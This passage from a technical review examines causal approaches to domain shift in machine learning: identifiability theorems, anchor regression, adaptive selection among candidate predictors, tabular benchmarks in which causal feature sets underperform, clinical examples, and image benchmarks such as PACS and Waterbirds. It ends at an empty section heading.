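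The iMSDA theorem requires fewer domains, but PACS still has too few. Kong and colleagues used four changing variables, for which their theorem requires nine domains, and PACS has only four, including the target. They also tried two and eight changing variables, which require five and 17 domains respectively.

These counts are sufficient conditions, so recovery may still be possible with fewer. Kong and colleagues tested the effect of the number of domains on simulated data with two changing and two invariant variables, for which their theorem requires five domains. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect recovery.

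| Simulated domains | Changing variables (correlation) | Invariant variables (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

Kong and colleagues suggest that the decent recovery with five domains helps explain why iMSDA works with a moderate number of domains. But five is the minimum the theorem requires for two changing variables, so that result does not show what happens with too few. Recovery was much worse with three domains, and PACS is further below the threshold, with four domains where nine are required.

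Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may not have enough domains, so they add a setting to the training loss that pushes the estimated noise variables towards independence. This improved accuracy, but independence alone does not identify hidden variables, as U1 and U2 showed. In *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2023) say that the required number of domains, monotonic changes and equal label frequencies are hard to achieve in practice. They propose identifying subspaces instead, to avoid such strict conditions. Ng and colleagues do not explain why their method should work on PACS with only three source domains.

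### From the theorem to an algorithm

Ng and colleagues' algorithm is called GAMA. It uses variational autoencoders (VAEs), pairs of networks in which an encoder compresses its input into a few random variables and a decoder reconstructs the input from them. Training has four parts:

1. An image network turns the picture into a list of features. A VAE compresses these into Ẑ and learns to reconstruct them.
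2. The developer divides Ẑ into four blocks, for the parents, children and spouses of the label and for everything else.
3. A second VAE predicts the label from the parents and a domain-specific parameter θ_Y. A third predicts the children from the label, the spouses and another parameter, θ_ch.
4. A classifier predicts the label from the three blanket blocks and both parameters.

In the source domains, the method uses the true labels to train the classifier and the second VAE. In the target domain, it learns θ_Y, θ_ch and the labels together by fitting the modelled relationships to the unlabelled images.

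The algorithm follows the theorem only loosely. The theorem requires the learned Markov network to have the fewest possible edges, but none of the six terms in the training loss counts edges. The developer also fixes the number of variables in each block in advance. The paper lists different loss weights for each of eight target domains. A developer without target labels would face the problem of choosing these weights, described in the previous section.

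### Benchmark scores

The other benchmark, Office-Home, also has four domains and consists of pictures of everyday objects. The table gives average accuracy in the target, with each domain serving as the target in turn:

| Method | Office-Home | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Source data only | 68.8% | 76.6% |
| DANN | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| iMSDA, source labels only | 67.2% | 82.1% |
| iMSDA, plus reward for confidence in the target | 75.8% | 92.0% |
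| iMSDA, complete | 76.2% | 93.5% |
| GAMA, without the VAE terms | 75.9% | not reported |
| GAMA, complete | 77.3% | 93.7% |

GAMA beats iMSDA by 1.1 points on Office-Home. On PACS the difference is less than 0.2 points over three runs, which is too small to favour either method.

The middle rows are more informative about causality. The largest gain for iMSDA comes from a term that rewards confident predictions on target images. A version with this term but none that models hidden variables comes within half a point of the full method on Office-Home and within 1.5 points on PACS. Kong and colleagues interpret the confidence term as enforcing the relationship between the hidden variables and the label. But a network can make confident predictions from any features that separate the target images into groups, including spurious ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a similar term added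 about ten points on one benchmark and five on another.

Removing all the VAE terms from GAMA lowers its Office-Home score by 1.4 points. The reduced version still beats training on source data alone by about seven points, so most of the improvement does not come from those terms.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that modelling changes in label frequencies helps. They resampled PACS to give its domains different mixes of classes. Their method reached 87.4% when the mixes differed moderately and 87.3% when they differed more, compared with 83.6% and 85.3% for ERM. When the mixes differed most, the alignment methods did worse than ERM. Ng and colleagues use the 87.4% figure when comparing GAMA with other methods on PACS, but the four domain scores behind that figure match those from the resampled data, so GAMA's lead of more than six points over Liu and colleagues' method is not a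 like-for-like result.

None of these scores shows that a method recovered the causal variables, because nobody knows the true hidden variables of a photograph or a sketch. Recovery can be measured in simulations, as in the experiment by Kong and colleagues. Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between true and estimated content variables in a simulation with five domains, where the label was a fixed, noiseless function of the content. For GAMA, Ng and colleagues report only accuracy and a visualisation of the learned features, so there is no direct evidence that its blocks correspond to parents, children and spouses.

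### Causal methods without a recovery theorem

Some UDA methods use causal reasoning but do not depend on identifying hidden variables from many domains. *Transporting Causal Mechanisms for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) addresses the problem that training on source labels tends to discard features that are useless for classification in the source but useful in the target. The paper treats this loss as confounding by an unobserved variable that differs between the domains. Removing the confounding would require knowing that variable, so the method uses learned transformations between source and target images as substitutes for it. The theorems above require three domains even when only one variable changes, so with one source and one target they do not guarantee that these transformations correspond to separate causal mechanisms.

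*Make the U in UDA Matter* (2023) introduces invariant consistency learning, which trains one classifier to match both the source labels and the clusters that the target images form. Suppose the scanner mark accompanies pneumonia in the source but not in the target. If the target X-rays form one cluster of sick patients and one of healthy patients, predictions based on the mark will conflict with the clusters, and training will reduce the classifier's reliance on it. If the X-rays instead cluster by scanner, training will increase that reliance. The method therefore doesn't require many different domains, but it assumes that the target clusters correspond to classes, which a developer cannot check without some target labels.

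## When the invariant predictor is worth its cost in accuracy

Even a method that finds exactly the right invariant features discards every feature whose link to the label might change, although some of those links may still hold in the target domain. The linear example shows how much accuracy this loses and when the loss is worth accepting. In it, frailty X1 causes severity, Y = X1 + N_Y, and severity affects image brightness, X2 = γY + N2, with γ = 1 in the source domain.

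### Small shifts, large shifts and relearning

On the source data, ERM arrives at the averaging predictor (X1 + X2)/2. In a target with a different γ, its mean squared error is

((1 − γ)² + (2 − γ)² + 1)/4,

where the three terms come from X1, N_Y and N2. The causal predictor X1 has an error of 1 for every γ. With unlimited target labels, a developer could refit both weights there and reach 1/(1 + γ²), the lowest error possible with these features.

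| γ in the target | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging predictor | 3.50 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Causal predictor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refitted in the target | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The averaging predictor's error equals 1 when γ² − 3γ + 1 = 0, which gives the crossover points γ ≈ 0.38 and γ ≈ 2.62. Even if brightness responds to severity only half as strongly as it did in the source, the old weights still give the lower error. Machlanski and colleagues make the same point more generally, that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a predictor that uses spurious features.

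Outside these limits the causal predictor is more accurate than one that keeps the old weight on brightness, but brightness usually still carries information that refitting can use. At γ = −1 refitting brings the error back to 0.5, the same as in the source, because an inverted image contains as much information as the original. At γ = 3 brightness measures severity so clearly that refitting cuts the error to a tenth of the causal predictor's. The causal predictor is the best possible only at γ = 0, where brightness adds no information beyond frailty.

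Relearning takes labels, and more of them when there are more features. For normally distributed variables, a least-squares fit of d features to n labels has an average error of

(lowest possible error) × (1 + d/(n − d − 1)).

With two features and γ = −1, six target labels are enough to beat the causal predictor on average. With 50 features, the error is still about twice the lowest possible after 100 labels.

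### Anchor regression and shifts of bounded size

A developer may expect the target to differ from the sources by more than the sources differ from each other, but not by an unlimited amount. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a compromise for this case. The anchor is a variable that marks where the differences come from, such as the hospital, and that none of the other variables affects. Within each hospital, the mean squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance of the misses around that average. Anchor regression weights the two parts differently:

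minimise (average variance of the misses) + λ · (average squared mean miss).

Setting λ = 1 gives ERM. A larger λ favours predictors that are right on average at every source hospital.

One of their examples resembles the earlier one in which smoking, H, is an unrecorded confounder:

X1 = A + H + N1,  Y = X1 + 2H + N_Y

The anchor A is +1 at one source hospital and −1 at the other, so one has frailer patients. H and the noise terms have variance 1. At a target hospital that shifts frailty by t, the predictor bX1 has an error of

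(b − 1)² t² + (b − 1)² + (3 − b)² + 1.

Only the first term depends on the shift. In the source data t² = 1, and anchor regression multiplies the first term by λ, which is equivalent to setting t² = λ. It therefore minimises the error at a hospital where the shift is √λ. Smaller shifts give smaller errors, so this error is also the largest over all shifts up to √λ.

| Predictor | b | Error at t = 0 | t = 1 | t = √5 ≈ 2.24 | t = 4 |
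|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (λ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (λ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 5.33 |
| Causal (λ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

ERM is more accurate than the causal predictor for shifts up to 2, twice the size of those in the source data. Anchor regression with λ = 5 becomes more accurate than ERM at a shift of about 1.5 and remains more accurate than the causal predictor up to about 3.5.

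For linear models with additive shifts, Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that any predictor's penalised source loss equals its worst error over a set of shifts. These shifts lie in the directions in which the source domains differ, and are up to √λ times the typical size in those directions. No value of λ protects against shifts in other directions. In an example where the shift acts on the hidden confounder, ERM and anchor regression with λ = 5 both predict more accurately than the causal predictor at every shift size.

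We can also read λ as a level of caution. If all the variables are normally distributed, anchor regression minimises the error level that a given share of domains stay below. That share is 68% for ERM and 95% for λ = 3.84.

Anchor regression does not help when γ changes. In the brightness example, every variable has a mean of zero at every hospital, whatever γ is. Any linear predictor therefore has an average error of zero at every hospital, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression gives the same predictor as ERM for every λ.

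A single λ also handles rare shifts badly. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example in which 90% of the data come from domains with a shift of size 1 in one feature, and 10% from domains with a shift of size 3 in another. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so covering the rare shifts requires λ = 10. That also protects against shifts of size 3 in the first feature, which never occur in the source domains, and it lowers accuracy in the common domains. Londschien instead averages each domain's squared mean residual over only the fraction of domains where it is largest. With that fraction set to 10%, λ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

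On real hospital data the gains from anchor regression have been small. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases to predict creatinine, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead. A version of the method built on decision trees reduced the squared error by about 1% for four of the target databases and by about 3% for a Chinese children's hospital. The linear version gained 1–3% on three targets. For several targets, a model trained only on target patients needed about twice as many of them to match the best anchor model as to match the model without the anchor penalty.

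These gains depend on choosing λ well. Selecting it by holding out one source database at a time usually gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the least similar targets.

In the same study, the best approach depends on the number of labelled target patients. With very few, it is best to use the source model unchanged. With more, refitting the source model on them works better, and with enough of them the source data add nothing. At the children's hospital, fewer than 100 patients were enough to match the models trained on the other databases.

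### Letting a few target labels choose

Kostin and colleagues study what causal knowledge adds when a few target labels are available. The developer starts from a list of feature sets that might be invariant and fits a linear model on each to plentiful source data. The list also includes the set of all features, in case the shift is small. The target labels then decide among the candidates. With d features, n target labels and M candidates, the procedure splits the target data into halves and takes two steps:

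1. **Guard against negative transfer.** Negative transfer occurs when using source data makes the target error higher than training on the target labels alone would. The procedure fits a target-only model to one half of the data. It keeps the candidates whose predictions differ from that model's by a mean square of at most order d/n. If none qualifies, it outputs the target-only model.
2. **Average and narrow down.** On the other half, it combines the remaining candidates into a weighted average that has low target error. It drops candidates whose predictions differ from the average by more than order (log M)/n, where M now counts only the remaining candidates, and repeats this until the list stops shrinking. The output is the final average or, if a round would drop every candidate, the candidate closest to the average.

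The averaging matters because picking the candidate with the lowest error on n labels guarantees an error only within order √((log M)/n) of the best candidate's, which is much weaker than (log M)/n.

Kostin and colleagues measure performance by excess error, the amount by which a model's target error exceeds that of the best linear predictor there. They prove that, with high probability, the procedure's excess error is at most the smaller of

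C · d/n  and  ε + Δ_max + 3r.

The first quantity is the usual guarantee for a target-only model, so the procedure avoids negative transfer up to a constant factor. In the second, ε is the excess error of the best candidate, and r is a term due to limited source data that shrinks to zero as the data grow. Δ_max is the largest gap in target error between the best candidate and any candidate too close to it for the target labels to rule out. If the best candidate is nearly optimal and all the others are worse by more than order (log M)/n, Δ_max is zero and the procedure does as well as if the developer had known the best candidate from the start.

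A lower bound shows that gaps of about this size are necessary. When the target errors of two candidates differ by Δ and n is below a constant divided by Δ, any method that picks one of the two will, on some distributions, do as badly as the worse candidate with at least some fixed probability. Even a method that may blend the candidates, or do anything else, can have an excess error of Δ/8. The two bounds match for two candidates, but Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the factor log M is necessary for longer lists.

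The orders of magnitude for 50 features and 100 target labels, with natural logarithms and all constants omitted, are:

| Quantity | Order | 8 candidates | All 2⁵⁰ feature sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error, target-only model | d/n | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss from picking the lowest error | √((log M)/n) | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Gap that the procedure needs | (log M)/n | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates. With eight candidates, a gap of about 0.02 is enough to gain from the source data. Without any causal knowledge, the required gap is nearly as large as the target-only model's excess error, unless the first step removes most of the candidates. If two candidates differ by only 0.005, 100 labels can't reliably separate them, but choosing the worse one adds only 0.005 to the error.

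The omitted constants could change any of these entries severalfold. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d log d, which is about 196 for 50 features, so 100 labels may be too few for it to apply.

### When causal knowledge changes the outcome

The gaps in error between the predictors depend on the size of the shift. Kostin and colleagues work through an example in which X1 and X2 cause the label, Y = X1 + X2 + noise, and X3 and X4 are noisy measurements of Y. All noise has variance 1. In the target domain, the equations for X1, X2 and X3 each shift by t. The model that uses all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. The stable blanket, {X1, X2, X4}, has an error of 1/2 for every t, and the two causes alone have an error of 1.

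The stable blanket therefore predicts better than the full model once t exceeds √1.5, or about 1.2, while a model on the causes alone does so only once t exceeds about 2.4. Part of the accuracy lost to invariance in this example comes from using a smaller invariant set than necessary. Invariant causal prediction can make this loss worse. If two source domains differ only in X1, it returns {X1}, and a model on X1 alone fails badly in the target because X2 shifts too. But the stable blanket is among the sets the invariance test accepts, which is why Kostin and colleagues keep the whole list and use target labels to choose from it.

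In simulations with four or eight target labels, the procedure used the full model when shifts were small. When shifts were large, it reached the stable blanket's error of 1/2 even with all 16 feature sets as candidates, because the unstable models' errors were so large that a few labels were enough to rule them out. Causal knowledge made a difference for medium shifts, where the procedure with four labels did worse than the stable blanket, and more candidates made it worse still. Eight labels removed much of this loss.

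The tests on real data are encouraging but narrow. One test used the light tunnel described earlier, with three source settings and a target setting that strongly changed one sensor. The pooled source model had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then the output of invariant causal prediction. The adaptive procedure had a low error with few labels, and with more labels it did better than picking the candidate with the lowest error.

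Another test involved predicting brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel, using features from CLIP, a pretrained image network. The 21 candidates came from training with ERM, IRM and a method that minimises the largest source error on every combination of three source settings. When trained on all three sources, the methods produced similar models with high target error because the sources differed too little. Picking the best candidate led to negative transfer, which the adaptive procedure avoided.

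A third experiment, on gene activity, provides little evidence about causal knowledge. None of the 512 feature sets passed the invariance test, so Kostin and colleagues used all of them as candidates. In all three experiments, they estimated the procedure's two cut-offs from the target labels, using a rule of thumb that doesn't guarantee that the theorem's conditions hold.

### What remains without target labels

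Both steps of the procedure need target labels, so neither is possible in UDA. We can still list the candidates from source data and causal knowledge, and measure how much their predictions differ on unlabelled target inputs. Two models' root-mean-square errors can't differ by more than the root-mean-square difference between their predictions. If the candidates nearly agree on the target X-rays, the choice between them therefore has little effect on accuracy.

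If the predictors disagree, the inputs may not be enough to tell which one to use. In the earlier example, inverted images and a changed exposure gave the same distribution of inputs, but one predictor had an error of 0.5 in the first case and 2.5 in the second. No number of unlabelled X-rays can settle the choice, but a few labelled ones probably would, because the difference in error is so large.

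Target inputs can help the developer choose λ in anchor regression, but they leave a similar ambiguity. In the smoking example, the developer can work out t from average frailty at the target hospital. If frailty itself has shifted, the developer can do better than anchor regression by predicting 2X1 − t, which has an error of 3 for any t. If patients are frailer because more of them smoke, the right prediction is 2X1 + t, and using 2X1 − t gives an error of 3 + 4t², or 19 when t = 2. The developer can use source labels to tell which kind of shift separates the source hospitals, but in UDA has to assume that the target differs from them in the same way.

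## Tests on real and benchmark domain shifts

In the linear example, the causal predictor is more accurate than the averaging predictor only if γ moves far from its source value. Only data can show how often real domains differ by that much. Nastl and Hardt looked for such cases in 16 classification tasks that use tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark for domain shifts in tabular data. In the diabetes task, for example, the models train on white survey respondents and predict for respondents of other races.

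### Sorting the features

The columns of these tables have plain meanings, such as age or education, so Nastl and Hardt could classify them by consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the feature. Their larger "arguably causal" set adds features that affect the label but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly affect the label. They called a feature anticausal if the label almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

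For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change their habits. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anticausal, since diabetes raises the risk of each. Three of the tasks show how much the sets differ in size:

| Task | Source → target | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anticausal |
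|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | white → other races | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Poverty | US citizens → non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |
| Death in hospital | other payers → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none |

On each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and several neural networks. For the eight tasks with enough source domains, they added 11 more, including IRM, risk extrapolation and DANN. They tried 50 settings of each and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out source data. The final comparison used the models with the best combinations of source and target accuracy. This slightly inflates the results for every feature set, because a developer without target labels could not select models by target accuracy.

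### Causal features against all features

In all 16 tasks, the models with all the features were the most accurate in both the source and target domains, up to sampling error. The arguably causal set always did at least as well as the causal set. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label. In the task of predicting death in hospital, the causal set consists of age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight. It leaves out the vital signs that intensive-care staff routinely check, which are only arguably causal.

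Causal predictors generally did not lose less accuracy than the others when the domain changed. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal ones. Causal features had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where the model predicted the majority label. A small drop is weak evidence of stability because the accuracy of a constant guess depends only on how common the label is. In the poverty task, the accuracy of a constant guess differs by 21.6 percentage points between citizens and non-citizens.

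Five tasks had anticausal features. Models using only these features predicted no better than a constant guess in the source domain, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the target domain. Yet adding the anticausal features to the causal or arguably causal ones improved target accuracy in all five tasks.

Accuracy depends only on the yes-or-no predictions, which may explain how features that don't improve it alone can do so in combination. Suppose that 10% of people have diabetes, and that obesity and high blood pressure are each four times as common among them as among other people. If the two are independent given the diagnosis, either one raises the chance of diabetes to 31%, so the best guess is still "no". Both together raise it to 64%, so the best guess becomes "yes". The result also fits the theory of the stable blanket, in which effects of the label improve prediction as long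 as the shift does not change the equations that generate them.

In the eight tasks that allowed a comparison, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods designed to find invariance never beat ordinary models trained on the hand-picked, arguably causal features. IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the hand-picked causal sets in three tasks, and risk extrapolation's in four. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the methods may have found a similar causal representation or may have had little predictive power, but the accuracies don't show which explanation is right.

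Invariant causal prediction was run on six tasks and identified causes in only one. The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, identified causes in four of 14 tasks. For unemployment, it selected occupation and weeks worked in the past year, although weeks worked is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

Nastl and Hardt also checked whether mistakes in sorting features by causal status could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time, added features to the arguably causal set one at a time, and tried 500 random feature sets in each of 14 tasks. Smaller sets beat the full set in only one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online tutoring program. All the sets that did so left out the skill being tested, an obvious cause of the answer. The mix of skills differs greatly between the source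 and target schools, so the models may have had too few examples of some skills to learn a stable relationship between skill and answer.

### Were the causal features really causal?

Machlanski and colleagues reply that these experiments did not test the causal theory under its own assumptions. They examined income, public health coverage and voting, the three tasks in which causal features had done worst compared with all features. In the income task, place of birth and race counted as causal, but their relationship with income changed greatly between regions. The same was true of age and difficulties with vision or memory in the health coverage task. Many features outside the causal sets had nearly the same relationship with the label in source and target, so a model that used them had a reliable advantage.

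They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before calling a feature causal. Nastl and Hardt did measure stability, but only after they had chosen the features and run the models, so the results could not influence which features they classed as causal. If a feature counted as causal only when its link to the label was stable, a test could hardly disprove the claim that causal features transfer.

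The plots behind the reply also treat each feature separately, while the theory concerns the label's distribution given all its causes together. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where A and B both have variance 1. If A and B are uncorrelated in the source domain but have a correlation of 0.5 in the target, the slope of Y on A alone rises from 1 to 1.5, even though A is a cause of Y and its mechanism hasn't changed. An unstable relationship between a single feature and the label is therefore not enough to show that the feature was misclassified or that there was a hidden confounder.

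But missing causes are very likely in these tables. No survey records everything that determines a person's income, and the five causal features for death in hospital omit the illness itself. Nastl and Hardt accept that their results don't contradict the theorem, but argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. Their experiments are good evidence that restricting a model to the causes experts can name usually reduces accuracy in such tables. The reply gives a credible reason for this loss, but its only example of a causal predictor doing better is a simulation. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in particular target domains, so their experiments don't show how the predictors compare in the worst case.

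Another possible explanation is that most features in such tables cause the label, which would keep P(Y | X) stable and favour ordinary training. *When Shift Happens* (2025) tested this in simulations with 50 features, varying the share that were causes from none to all. Ordinary methods again came closer to the best achievable target accuracy than methods such as IRM. This suggests that the direction of causation isn't the main reason ordinary methods do better. The paper attributes the shifts to hidden confounding instead.

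Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation. They argue that if every domain is a reweighted version of the others, with no case given zero weight, the most accurate rule in one domain is also the most accurate in the rest. This holds when the weights depend only on the features, which is covariate shift, but can fail when they also depend on the label. In the earlier label-shift example, shadows appear in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. If only 10% of patients had pneumonia, the chance of pneumonia given a shadow would be 31%, and the most accurate rule would no longer diagnose pneumonia in patients with a shadow.

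### Evidence from hospitals

Critical-care records show a similar pattern. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) introduces cDEEP, a network that predicts from the direct causes selected by a causal discovery method. In one test, it was trained on patients admitted before 2014 and evaluated on later ones. The causal version predicted well out of distribution, but a version fine-tuned on all the variables did even better, and beat IRM, risk extrapolation and other methods in most comparisons. Starting from the causal model may explain part of the fine-tuned version's success, but the non-causal variables also helped.

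Nastl and Hardt describe two clinical cases in which causal reasoning may be more useful. In the first, researchers used inpatient records from 78 hospitals to find pneumonia patients with a low risk of death, whom doctors could safely treat at home. Patients with asthma appeared to have a low risk because hospitals sent them to intensive care as a matter of policy. The aggressive treatment there lowered their death rate, but they would not have received it at home.

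Restricting the model to features that cause death would not have corrected this error, because asthma did lower the risk in those hospitals by leading to better treatment. The developers would have had to include the treatment in the model or estimate the risk without intensive care. The case supports modelling how a hospital's decisions affect the outcome, which is a more demanding use of causal knowledge than selecting features.

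In the second case, models trained on a hospital's records from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate when the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, because the new system changed which measurements were recorded and how. Accuracy fell much less when experts first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. The grouping is a simple representation Φ(X) that stays the same when the software changes. Nastl and Hardt think this could count as support for causal modelling if the groups reflect causal relationships, but matching different records of one quantity requires no causal graph.

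Developers of clinical prediction models rarely use causal methods, according to Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024) in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*. They searched the literature up to September 2023 for ways to build models that stay accurate in new populations. Only 13 of the 1,761 articles from their database search qualified, and five more that they found through citations or already knew brought the total to 18. They called for comparisons between causal methods and other approaches on simulated and real data. The accuracy figures above also leave out calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks. In one study they review, combining models from several healthcare databases made it easier to rank patients by risk in a new database, but the predicted risks were still poorly calibrated.

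### Image benchmarks since DomainBed

In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite of image datasets and a common procedure for comparing domain generalisation methods. According to Nastl and Hardt, the DomainBed paper found no method that systematically beat ERM, and the TableShift paper later found much the same for tabular data. Newer UDA methods have had uneven results. JointDIP's average result on DomainNet only matched that of ordinary alignment, and GAMA barely beat iMSDA on PACS.

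A recent method addresses one possible reason for these failures, that a fixed type of invariance may not suit the causal structure of the data. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, start from the same three families of causal graph as Wang and Veitch, which call for conditional, predictive and marginal invariance. Their method, SaCRL, needs labels from several source domains. It measures how badly the current representation violates each type of invariance, giving three scores V₁, V₂ and V₃, and minimises

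(average loss in the worst half of the source domains) + λ · (α₁V₁ + α₂V₂ + α₃V₃).

The weight α_k is proportional to exp(−βV_k), so the type with the smallest violation receives the most weight. For example, violations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 give weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 when β = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 when β = 10. Training starts with a small β and raises it, which keeps the method from committing to one type while the representation is still poor. The reasoning is that a representation can satisfy the right invariance, but not a wrong one, without discarding predictive information.

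The table gives average accuracy in the held-out domain. VLCS consists of four photograph collections. CIRCE is a method that always enforces conditional invariance.

| Method | Type of invariance | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 62.2% | 74.3% | 56.5% |
| IRM | predictive | 62.2% | 74.5% | 56.1% |
| Risk extrapolation | equal risk | 62.0% | 73.6% | 55.9% |
| CIRCE | conditional | 61.4% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
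| SaCRL | chosen in training | 64.3% | 78.7% | 59.6% |

SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1, 4.4 and 3.1 points and was the most accurate method in all 12 held-out domains. None of the methods with a fixed invariance consistently improved on ERM. However, Behnam and Wang chose λ using accuracy in the test domain, which a developer could not do in practice. SaCRL also differs from ERM by emphasising the worst source domains, and it keeps the best of at least ten training runs from different starting points. The benchmark scores don't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of choosing an invariance.

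It is also doubtful that SaCRL found the causal structure of the pictures. On PACS it chose conditional invariance when the held-out style was art or sketches, and predictive invariance when it was photographs or cartoons. Leaving out a different style should not change whether the pictures cause their labels. Statistical tests rejected even the least violated invariance in all four cases, so Behnam and Wang claim only that the chosen structure was the closest of the three. SaCRL did better on data simulated from published causal networks, where the structure was known, and chose correctly in 75–95% of runs. On Colored MNIST its accuracy of 45.2% was higher than that of the other methods but below the 50% expected from guessing.

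### What pretrained networks change

All the methods in the table used a ResNet18 network pretrained on ImageNet. Behnam and Wang froze this network and trained only a small one on top. Freezing gives every method the same image features, but it also limits what any of them can learn. ERM's 62.2% on PACS is far below the 76.6% that ordinary source training reached in the comparison with GAMA, although the networks and training settings may also have differed in other ways.

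When Behnam and Wang fine-tuned the whole network with photographs as the held-out style, SaCRL's advantage disappeared. Averaged over three runs, SaCRL reached 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They attribute this to photographs resembling ImageNet, so that the pretrained network was already close to its best possible accuracy. With the frozen network, SaCRL's advantage on photographs had been only 0.8 points, so this was the least promising style for finding a benefit. Repeating the comparison on sketches, where the advantage had been 2.9 points, would better test whether SaCRL helps a network that can adjust its own features.

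ResNet18 is small by current standards, and these results may not carry over to large vision and language models. The pretraining data for such models probably include many sketches and cartoons. If so, holding out one of these styles no longer tests a new domain.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

PACS varies the style of the pictures, whereas other benchmarks test whether a model relies on a particular misleading feature. The usual examples are Waterbirds, where the background is associated with the type of bird, and a version of CelebA where a person's sex is associated with hair colour. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, turned both into UDA problems. They divided each dataset into four groups by label and misleading feature, then used the smallest group as the target and the other three as the source. For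 Waterbirds, 56 unlabelled target images were available for training.

Their own method draws ten random samples from the source data and fits a simple classifier to each. It then trains a final classifier to do well against an opponent who chooses, within set limits, how to combine the ten classifiers' predicted label probabilities and how to alter the features of the target images. These choices represent uncertainty about P(Y | X) and about the target inputs.

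This is robust optimisation, not a causal method. Like the causal predictor, it guards against a worst case, but it defines the possible shifts by random sampling rather than by interventions on a causal graph. It does not identify causes or require a mechanism to stay fixed. Kim and colleagues say it guides the model towards features that are invariant across the plausible targets, but its guarantee covers only targets within the limits they set.

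In the table, ICON is the invariant consistency method that matches predictions to clusters of target images. GroupDRO minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest loss, so it needs group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.4% | 35.5% |
| DANN | 35.8% | 23.5% |
| ICON | 54.2% | 31.1% |
| GroupDRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% |
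| Kim and colleagues, tuned with a few target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| GroupDRO, trained with target labels | 90.6% | 89.3% |

The new method did much better than the other methods trained without target labels, even when those methods could use a few target labels to choose their settings. On Colored MNIST, though, every method trained without target labels stayed below 8%. DANN did worse than ERM on both photograph collections, as the theory of label-flipping features would predict.

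The design of the test is another reason alignment fails. Each group combines one label with one value of the misleading feature, so the target contains a single class, such as waterbirds on land. If a quarter of the source birds were waterbirds, a perfectly aligned classifier with no source errors would get at least 75% of the target wrong, even if the backgrounds were not misleading. A model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100%. High accuracy on this target shows that the model recognises waterbirds on land, but not whether it has started to mistake landbirds for waterbirds.

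A more common test on Waterbirds includes some images from all four groups in training and reports the accuracy in the worst group. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) applied the idea of counterfactual invariance. They cut out each bird, used an image generator to place it in four new backgrounds, and trained a network to represent the copies similarly. They then fine-tuned the network with GroupDRO. Its accuracy in the worst group was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ERM. Training with GroupDRO on the new images, without first learning to represent the copies similarly, gave 89.6%.

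Existing methods came close to this without generated images. GroupDRO alone reached 91.6%, and retraining only the last layer of an ERM-trained network on a balanced set of labelled images reached 92.3%. The second result suggests that the ERM representation already contained the information needed to recognise the birds, and that the network failed mainly because its last layer put too much weight on the background. A developer with a few suitable labels may therefore not need to learn an invariant representation, but in UDA those labels are missing.

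### Do the benchmarks contain the right shifts?

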